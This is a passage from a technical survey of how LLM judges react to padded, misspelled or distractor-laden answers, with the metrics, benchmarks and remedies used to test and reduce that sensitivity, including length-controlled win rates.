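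The method assumes that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction. Padding can easily violate this assumption. If the model adds "at St Mary's Hospital" when lengthening an answer and removes the phrase when shortening the answer again, the extra fact doesn't cancel out.

### Edits that change more than length

Human checks may find more altered facts than a tester expects. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad scientific claims without changing their meaning. The model added phrases such as "as is well known" and "as is often observed", which look like filler but are claims about the evidence. For 67% of 46 padded claims, most annotators thought the padding changed how much was being claimed.

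Three revisions of the prompt didn't stop this. A program that rejected any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list worked better, reducing the figure to 11% of 46 new items. The annotators still disagreed about descriptions added to a name, like "Alexander Fleming, the Scottish bacteriologist". One of the three thought such additions changed the claim in 32 of the 46 items, while the other two almost never thought so. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which annotators agreed too little, so they left padding out of their main results. A factual padding test can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking annotators only whether the edit added, removed or altered a claim. "The Scottish bacteriologist" would then clearly fail, because it adds a claim.

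An edit can also change a verdict through its spelling or punctuation. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied judges that measure social bias in other texts. The 3,822 responses answered questions that might invoke a stereotype, such as which of two employees lacked stamina. The judge decided whether each response supported one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added typing errors or informal spellings, or removed punctuation, and ran the judge again. The table shows the results when typing errors affected roughly a quarter of the words.

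| Judge | Changed from neither person to one of them | Changed from one person to neither |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

A researcher using the Llama judge would have concluded that the misspelled responses were more biased, although only the spelling had changed. Removing punctuation changed 4.3% of the Llama judge's verdicts, compared with 10.7% for typing errors. For GPT-5.4, the difference between the two directions could easily be due to chance.

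Ryu and colleagues didn't have people check that the misspelled responses kept their meaning, and some errors fell in the names that the judge had to match to the options. They also measured changes in the verdicts without establishing which verdicts were right. But the study shows that spelling can shift verdicts mostly in one direction, as real bias would. If a rewriting model corrects the spelling while it pads an answer, a tester could mistake the effect of the spelling for an effect of the padding.

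A same-length rewrite can help separate the effect of rewording from the effect of added length. The tester has the same model reword the answer without lengthening it, then compares the scores of the original, reworded and padded versions. If rewording alone changes the score as much as padding does, length isn't the explanation. If only padding changes the score, and people have confirmed that the padded version keeps the original facts, the evaluator is probably responding to the length or the repetition.

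### What the prompt rewards

A lower score after a distractor is added may be legitimate if the prompt asks for relevance as well as correctness. A single overall score can't show which of the two fell, so the control is to score the same pair of answers separately on each. If the sentence about Scotland lowers only the relevance score, the evaluator is working as it should. If it lowers both, irrelevance may be affecting the correctness score.

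A comparison like Soumik's expansion and truncation pairs controls for completeness. If a judge told to reward thorough answers also favours padding that adds no facts, the instructions don't explain its preference.

### Reruns and reworded prompts

A verdict can also change without any edit. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work that found judges substantially inconsistent with themselves even under a fixed prompt. The rerun baseline accounts for this inconsistency, but it doesn't show how much the verdicts depend on the prompt's wording.

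Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured both for 25 judges. For factuality, the judges classified 250 statements from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. One prompt asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and another asked "Is the following statement accurate?" The researchers ran each prompt twice and calculated

$$\Delta = \text{agreement between wordings} - \text{agreement on a repeat}.$$

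On average, rewording the prompt reduced agreement on factuality by 5.7 percentage points more than repeating it did. The drop varied widely between judges. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same verdict 99.2% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 97.6% when it was reworded, while Magistral Small fell from 94.4% to 80.4%. The average drop was larger (18.1 points) when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, partly because a five-point scale leaves more room to disagree.

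A padding test uses the same prompt for the original and padded answers, but the effect of padding may be specific to that prompt, as Soumik's results suggest. To control for this, the test can be repeated under several equivalent prompts, comparing the original and padded answers within each.

Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the subtraction tends to make noisy judges look less sensitive than they are. Padding tests have the same weakness. When they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness (software that handled the items in batches), its factuality verdicts became less consistent both on repeats and between wordings. Agreement on repeats fell more, from 100% to 91%, so the apparent effect of rewording shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0.

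The arithmetic is simple for a judge that answers yes or no. Suppose it accepts an answer with probability p under one wording and q under the other. If both prompts are repeated, the expected difference in agreement is

$$\Delta = -(p-q)^2.$$

The same formula applies if p is the probability of accepting the original answer and q the probability of accepting the padded one. If padding raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, acceptance rises by 20 points but agreement falls by only 4. Rerunning only the original can hide the effect entirely. A judge that accepts the original half the time will match its first verdict half the time when rerun on the original, and also half the time on the padded version, even if padding makes it accept every time. The tester should run both versions several times and compare their acceptance rates, rather than relying on the robustness rate alone.

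### Benchmarks that surface features can solve

High accuracy on a benchmark might seem to rule out a dependence on surface features, but it can't if those features also predict the labels. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested this on the version of TruthfulQA that pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for each of 790 questions. They trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, on six features of the answers:

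- the number of negations
- whether the answer opens with one
- the rate of hedging
- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- the variety of the vocabulary

The classifier was given neither the questions nor any information about meaning, yet it labelled answers from held-out pairs with an accuracy of 0.689, where guessing would give 0.5. Most of the information came from negation. Removing the negation count lowered accuracy to 0.625, while removing the word count lowered it by only 0.006. This makes sense because TruthfulQA is about misconceptions, and the right answer is often that something does not happen. An evaluator could therefore do fairly well on it by favouring denials, though the result doesn't show that any particular evaluator does so.

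Answer length predicts correctness much better in HaluEval, a benchmark of accurate and hallucinated answers, than in TruthfulQA. The hallucinated answers to HaluEval's questions average 11.2 words, and the accurate ones average 2.3. A classifier using the same six features separates them with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.715 for TruthfulQA. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. An evaluator that rejected anything longer than a few words would score very well on HaluEval, but padding the accurate answers would lower its score and reveal its reliance on length.

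The problem extends to benchmarks that supply evidence. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval, and Namjoo and colleagues predicted the labels on those examples with an AUC of 0.971 without using the question or the source text. A high score on those examples therefore doesn't show that a checker used the source. Namjoo and colleagues propose removing the pairs that make the labels easiest to guess, and their reduced version of TruthfulQA, with 476 pairs, has an AUC of 0.528.

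Controlling for length can also overcorrect. Chen and colleagues found that RewardBench's rule against longer preferred responses had made the shorter response the right choice in 59.7% of pairs, which would benefit a judge biased toward short answers. It is worth checking how well length alone predicts a benchmark's labels before using it for a padding test.

### A test bank with matched decoys

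Another option is to build the answers so that their length is less closely related to their quality. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, wrote 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten statements, and generated 210 answers that each contained a random selection of the statements. Zhu replaced most of the missing statements with sentences of similar length on the same topic but with different content, and left out the rest. Zhu calls these replacement sentences distractors, but they are closer to fact-changing controls, because each replaces a statement the judge checks for. Some are false, such as one in an answer about refrigerators which says that evaporation releases heat into the interior instead of absorbing it.

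Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer contained each statement on its checklist. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. Nearly all the errors gave answers credit for statements they didn't contain. The judge credited 10.4% of the missing statements and overlooked 0.1% of those present. A team that looked only at the overall error rate would miss how lenient the judge was.

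The replacement sentences did not necessarily cause this. In the refrigerator example, the judge correctly rejected the false sentence about evaporation. Its only mistake was to credit a statement about an expansion valve, which the answer had left out without putting anything in its place. The judge may have supplied the missing information from its own knowledge.

Several features of the test limit what we can conclude from the 4.72% error rate. Answers with more sentences still tended to contain more of the statements (a correlation of 0.63), so total length remained informative even after individual sentences were matched. The statements appeared word for word in the answers, which made the task closer to finding a sentence than to judging facts. And if all the verdicts on the 30 unusable responses counted as errors, the error rate would be 18.3%.

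Zhu's main argument is about reliability statistics borrowed from educational testing, which need no correct labels. One of these, KR-20, measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no items ranks the answers. With K items, a share p_j of answers credited with item j, and a variance s² in the total scores, it is

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right).$$

The KR-20 formula does not take into account whether verdicts are correct. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so the low value did not indicate a bad judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality. A change in a statistic like this after padding could therefore come from a change in the spread of scores, with no change in accuracy. The tester needs labels to measure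 how often the judge is wrong.

### Would passing both tests be enough?

An evaluator that ignores distractors and padding might also ignore errors. Chen and colleagues measured the two kinds of response separately, using

$$S = P(\text{same verdict after a harmless edit}), \qquad R = P(\text{different verdict after a meaning-changing edit}).$$

A judge that always returns the same verdict has a robustness rate, S, of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Averaging S and R would give both judges 0.5, so a tester needs to report them separately.

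Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, both before and after the claims were edited. Some edits were harmless changes to formatting, tone or word order. Others made the claim broader or more confident, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Three people independently decided whether each edit took the claim beyond its evidence. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. They changed their verdict 44.5% of the time when a quantifier was strengthened and 21.0% of the time when a hedge was removed.

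These edits are subtler than changing 1928 to 1938, and the task was to judge overstatement, not truth, so the gap could be much smaller for a plain factual error. But the result shows that real judges, like an imaginary one that accepts everything, can be stable without being sensitive.

If an evaluator is supposed to check answers against a source, its reaction to false edits doesn't show that it did so. A judge that learned in training when Fleming discovered penicillin will reject 1938 without using the article it was given. Earlier tests with altered sources and references showed that judges' own knowledge sometimes interferes. To check for this, the tester keeps the answer the same and changes the evidence so that the correct verdict changes.

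These are three separate requirements, as some simple hypothetical evaluators show. Each starts by accepting the answer "Alexander Fleming, in 1928" with the right evidence.

| Evaluator | Still accepts the padded answer | Rejects 1938 | Rejects the original if the evidence is about bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires an exact match with the reference | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks only that the answer and source share a topic | Yes | No | Yes |
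| Relies on its own memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Looks for the reference's name and year anywhere in the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the first three fails a different test, so passing any two tests doesn't guarantee passing the third. The fourth passes all three tests, but it would also accept "Alexander Fleming, in 1938, not 1928", because the right name and year both appear. So a tester needs several kinds of false answer, including some that mention the correct fact and deny it, and some that hide the error in padding.

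## Ways to make a judge less sensitive

Developers can try to make a whole-answer judge less sensitive to irrelevant content by changing its prompt, the steps it follows, its training or how they use its scores. Some of these changes have worked in particular experiments, but asking a judge to reason step by step sometimes strengthened its preference for longer answers. Few of the experiments checked whether the judge still caught factual errors.

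### Warnings, worked examples and self-reflection

The cheapest remedy is to add instructions to the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried three kinds with the five judges from their distraction tests, on Truthy-DPO and the chemistry questions:

- A warning described four biases and told the judge to filter out irrelevant details.
- Five worked examples for each bias showed a question with a misleading addition, the correct answer and the reason to ignore the addition.
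- A self-reflection prompt told the judge to check its own reasoning for bias, without naming any particular kind.

Wang and colleagues report that self-reflection reduced bias by up to 16% on factual questions. That figure comes from a test in which a false appeal to authority supported a wrong answer, not from the distractor test. The appeal lowered average accuracy in chemistry from 55% to 39%, and self-reflection brought it back to 55%.

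Worked examples gave inconsistent results on the chemistry questions. When the misleading statement was about majority opinion, the examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 43% to 30% but raised Llama 3.3's from 43% to 81%. Llama 3.3 had scored 35% without any misleading statement, so the examples must have done more than cancel the bias.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices by three of the judges in the distractor test on Truthy-DPO. The first figure in each pair is from trials where the irrelevant sentence named the preferred answer, and the second is from trials where it named the other answer. A judge unaffected by the sentence would score about the same in both cases.

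| Judge | No distractor | Distractor, no remedy | Warning | Self-reflection | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 62 | 45 / 73 | 44 / 74 | 42 / 72 | 59 / 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70b | 60 | 55 / 59 | 54 / 58 | 60 / 62 | 61 / 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65 | 60 / 66 | 66 / 70 | 62 / 66 | 69 / 67 |

Worked examples almost eliminated the distractor's effect on Llama, reducing the gap from 28 points to 1. The drop from 73% to 58% looks like a loss of accuracy, but the 73% was too high in the first place, because the distractor had pushed Llama away from the wrong answer. The warning and self-reflection left a gap of 30 points. The two reasoning models had small gaps to begin with, so their changes could easily be chance. (Llama's accuracy on this set without any misleading text varied from 62% to 68% between experiments.)

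In chemistry, Llama scored 43% whichever answer the distractor named, so there was no gap to reduce. Worked examples raised its scores to 55% and 52% but did not make it less sensitive to the distractor.

Because these figures measure correct choices, a judge couldn't do well by ignoring differences between the answers. But Wang and colleagues compared the three prompts only on items with misleading text, so the comparison doesn't show how the prompts affect accuracy on ordinary items. They also didn't test padding.

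### Better agreement, but more preference for length

Soumik compared several remedies on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, measuring how often each judge agreed with human preferences. The remedies included a rubric with five criteria, step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and judging each pair in both orders, with a tie declared if the verdicts differed. The combined strategy used all three.

Testing four strategies on five judges gave 20 comparisons with the ordinary prompt. Five looked significant at the usual 5% level, where about one would be expected to by chance. Soumik then applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. Three gains remained significant under one statistical test and two under another. The two that were significant under both tests came from the combined strategy, which raised agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% for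 Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third was Claude's rise to 65.2% with step-by-step reasoning.

Judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less sensitive to length. The next table shows the bias on Soumik's expansion pairs. A positive value means the judge preferred the longer response.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Step by step | Combined strategy |
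|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

In seven of the ten cases, the remedy moved the bias further from zero. With the combined strategy, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement of any judge, but its bias rose from 0.24 to 0.36. That is a net change of only six verdicts in 50, so the result for any one judge is weak evidence, but Soumik found no strategy that consistently reduced the bias across judges.

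One reason may be that some prompts lead a judge to declare fewer ties, which gives it more opportunities to choose an answer based on its length. Claude declared a tie in 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons with the ordinary prompt, but in only 4% when it reasoned step by step.

Soumik checked whether the judges could still recognise a worse response. On the truncation pairs, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A harder check used 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on these pairs from 74% to 87% and didn't lower any judge's accuracy. The combined strategy lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, although it had improved Llama's agreement with people on MT-Bench.

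The rule for ties probably explains much of Llama's loss. If a judge picks the better response in one order and the worse response in the other, the rule records a tie, which is wrong when one response is clearly better. Judging in both orders without any other change also lowered Llama's accuracy, to 60%. LLMBar doesn't isolate factual errors, so these results don't show how often the judges would miss a wrong date.

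### Does reasoning reduce the effect of padding?

Soumik's results suggest that reasoning can make a preference for length worse, but Jayarao and colleagues found the opposite. They tested Qwen 3 4B, a small open model that can either reason before its verdict or answer immediately. After another model lengthened the worse response in each pair, the judge's average score was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. When they added the irrelevant sentences about an animal shelter to the prompt, reasoning raised the average from 89.2% to 93.8%.

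It isn't clear what these percentages measure. Jayarao and colleagues call them consistency in the text but describe the same results as accuracy in a table caption. If they are the share of unchanged verdicts, reasoning made the judge less sensitive to padding. If they are accuracy, reasoning may only have made it a better judge overall. On the benchmark's difficult chat questions, accuracy before padding was 60.1% without reasoning and 78.8% with it. The scores after padding were 59.5% and 71.9%, so the reasoning judge would have lost more. (This comparison is rough, because the padding test used only some of the questions.)

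Even if the figures measure consistency, the benefit of reasoning may not be specific to padding. Reasoning also raised consistency from 83.4% to 91.3% when only the order of the responses changed. A judge whose verdicts change less often in general will also look more robust to padding.

The evidence that the judge still caught errors is better. When the judge reasoned, its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 77.1% to 96.1%. Its average accuracy across the benchmark rose by 10.5 points, and this took less than twice the computation. Giving the judge seven worked examples instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation. However, these gains were measured on unpadded responses. The length test padded only the worse response, so a judge that disliked long answers would also have done well on it.

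*Faithful or Fabricated?* compares three ways of prompting five open judges to choose between summaries. In the direct method, the judge gives a verdict and a brief explanation. The structured reasoning prompt lists accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency for the judge to consider. In Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion and supports them with quotations, then scores the summaries using only those notes, and adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

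The researchers added redundant text to one of two summaries and measured how far the outcomes moved toward the padded one.

| Method | Outcomes that moved toward the padded summary | Explanations that matched the cue from the padding |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4% to 11% | 30% to 55% |
| Structured reasoning | 9% to 14% | 48% to 70% |
| Evidence first | 0% to 2% | 15% to 26% |

Collecting evidence first almost eliminated the effect on verdicts. The effect was largest with structured reasoning, but the difference between structured reasoning and direct verdicts is less certain because their ranges overlap and the researchers report no confidence intervals.

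Some of the evidence-first method's success may come from ties. When the judges compared two equivalent summaries without labels, they declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases with this method, compared with 71% to 84% with structured reasoning and almost none with direct verdicts. Ties were correct for these pairs, but a judge reluctant to choose would also declare them. Because the two summaries had the same content, the padding test can't show whether the judge would still notice a factual difference, such as 1938 in one summary and 1928 in the other. A tester could check this by planting an error in one summary and seeing whether the judge still declares a tie.

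The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they differ in at least two ways. In Jayarao and colleagues' test, one response was better, so reasoning could help the judge see why. In the summary test, neither was better, and a list of criteria may have given the judge more ways to justify a preference. Soumik's results fit this explanation, since step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy on several LLMBar comparisons but often increased the preference for length when the longer response added nothing.

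The other difference is when the judge reasons. Qwen 3 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The structured prompt printed in *Faithful or Fabricated?* puts the verdict before the explanation, although the paper's text describes notes and scores that come before the verdict. If the judges followed the printed format, they chose a verdict before writing any reasoning. Only the evidence-first method clearly made them reason before the verdict. This difference can't explain Soumik's results, though, because those judges also reasoned first. Testing one judge on both kinds of pair, with and without reasoning, would help separate these explanations.

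### Separate criteria and several judges

Another option is to divide the work among several evaluators. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes a method from Google for auditing judges that does this, checks that a judge gives stable scores on repeated runs, and compares its verdicts with those of human experts.

The first part is useful as a baseline but can't detect a preference for length, because a judge that always chooses the longer answer is perfectly stable. For the second, Google recommends measures that correct for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa is one such measure:

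$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the experts use each label. Suppose 95 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts all 100. It agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0. Kappa can therefore help detect a judge that has stopped catching errors, even when raw agreement is high.

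One way to make a judge less sensitive is to give each evaluator a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score. Scoring each claim separately divides the work further, but it needs filters such as CORE to stop trivial claims from earning credit. Shortening the evidence is less promising, because Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge only the most relevant source passages slightly reduced the share of errors it detected.

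Google also recommends running at least two different models and comparing their scores. This would reveal a length bias only if the models' biases differ. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both preferred longer responses in Soumik's tests, so their agreement could reflect a shared mistake. Lagonsin does not report how much any of these steps reduces sensitivity to padding or distractors, or how they affect error detection.

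### Training a judge on misleading examples

Developers can also train a judge to ignore misleading features. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that measures 12 biases, including a preference for longer answers. The researchers used the same categories to design training data. They tested 11 judges that write out a verdict and 7 that only give a score, as reward models do.

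Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of responses that people had compared for quality. For each bias, they sampled 500 pairs and edited them to introduce the misleading feature. They then used a strong model to check the edited pairs and removed any in which the edit had changed which response was better. This check is useful, but a model that itself prefers longer responses could keep bad pairs or remove good ones.

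They distinguish bias from ordinary error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 may simply be bad at maths, whatever the length of the answer. To separate the two, they measure bias only on pairs that the judge got right before the edit. In effect, the measure is

$$P(\text{wrong after the edit} \mid \text{right before the edit}).$$

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and padding the worse responses makes it wrong on 12 of those 80. The bias is 12/80, or 15%. This measure excludes the 20 pairs the judge originally got wrong, so unlike the robustness rate, it ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right. It also needs a rerun baseline, because the judge starts out right on every pair counted, so any random change in its verdicts counts as bias.

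Zhou and colleagues illustrate length bias by comparing a short, correct statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 with a longer, false one presented as the result of a "detailed examination". The false statement also sounds more careful, so a judge that chose it might be responding to that impression of care rather than to the length.

For training, Zhou and colleagues generated worse responses that contain the misleading features. They used reinforcement learning for judges that write verdicts, and contrastive learning, which trains a model to separate better responses from worse ones, for judges that give scores. They report that the training reduced bias while largely preserving the judges' general ability to evaluate responses. This is some evidence that the judges didn't just become less sensitive to all differences between responses. But the benchmark is based on human preferences, so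 success on it doesn't establish that a judge still catches factual errors.

A judge can also overcorrect. If the padded response is always the worse one, the judge can learn to mark down long answers without learning to check the facts. Fein and colleagues suspect that something similar happened to newer reward models. Padding the better response as well, in both training and testing, would make length useless as a clue.

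### Correcting the final score

An older remedy leaves the judge unchanged and adjusts its results. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced a correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. It uses logistic regression to estimate how much of the judge's preference is associated with length:

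$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ_m − θ_b is the overall advantage of model m over the baseline b. The next term depends on the answer lengths, ℓ_m and ℓ_b, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function limits the effect of extreme differences, and φ measures how strongly length is associated with the judge's choice. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the question, γ_x, which may affect the two models differently.

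The developer corrects the score by removing the length term and averaging the resulting probabilities over all the questions. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes answers one standard deviation longer. If φ is 1 and the question's difficulty has no effect, the longer answer wins with probability σ(0.76), or 68%. Without the length term, the probability is 50%.

Dubois and colleagues found that the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This supports using the correction to predict general preferences, but it isn't evidence about factual correctness.

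The correction can also handle judges that prefer short answers, because φ can be negative. It can go wrong if it uses a fixed length penalty or a value of φ estimated with a different judge. If a judge's true φ is −0.5, the longer answer in the same example wins only 41% of the time. Estimating φ for this judge and removing the length term would restore the 50%. Assuming that φ is 1, as for the first judge, would instead lower the win rate to 24%, which is more than twice as far from 50% as the uncorrected rate.

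Even a correctly estimated φ describes an association, which may not be a bias. If longer answers contain more errors, as Zhao and colleagues found for GPT-4o's biographies, the regression could attribute their lower scores to length and remove a penalty they deserved for those errors.

The correction also adjusts only the average over many answers, so individual verdicts stay the same. If a judge rejects "Alexander Fleming, in 1938" but accepts a padded version of it, correcting the model's win rate doesn't make the judge catch the error.
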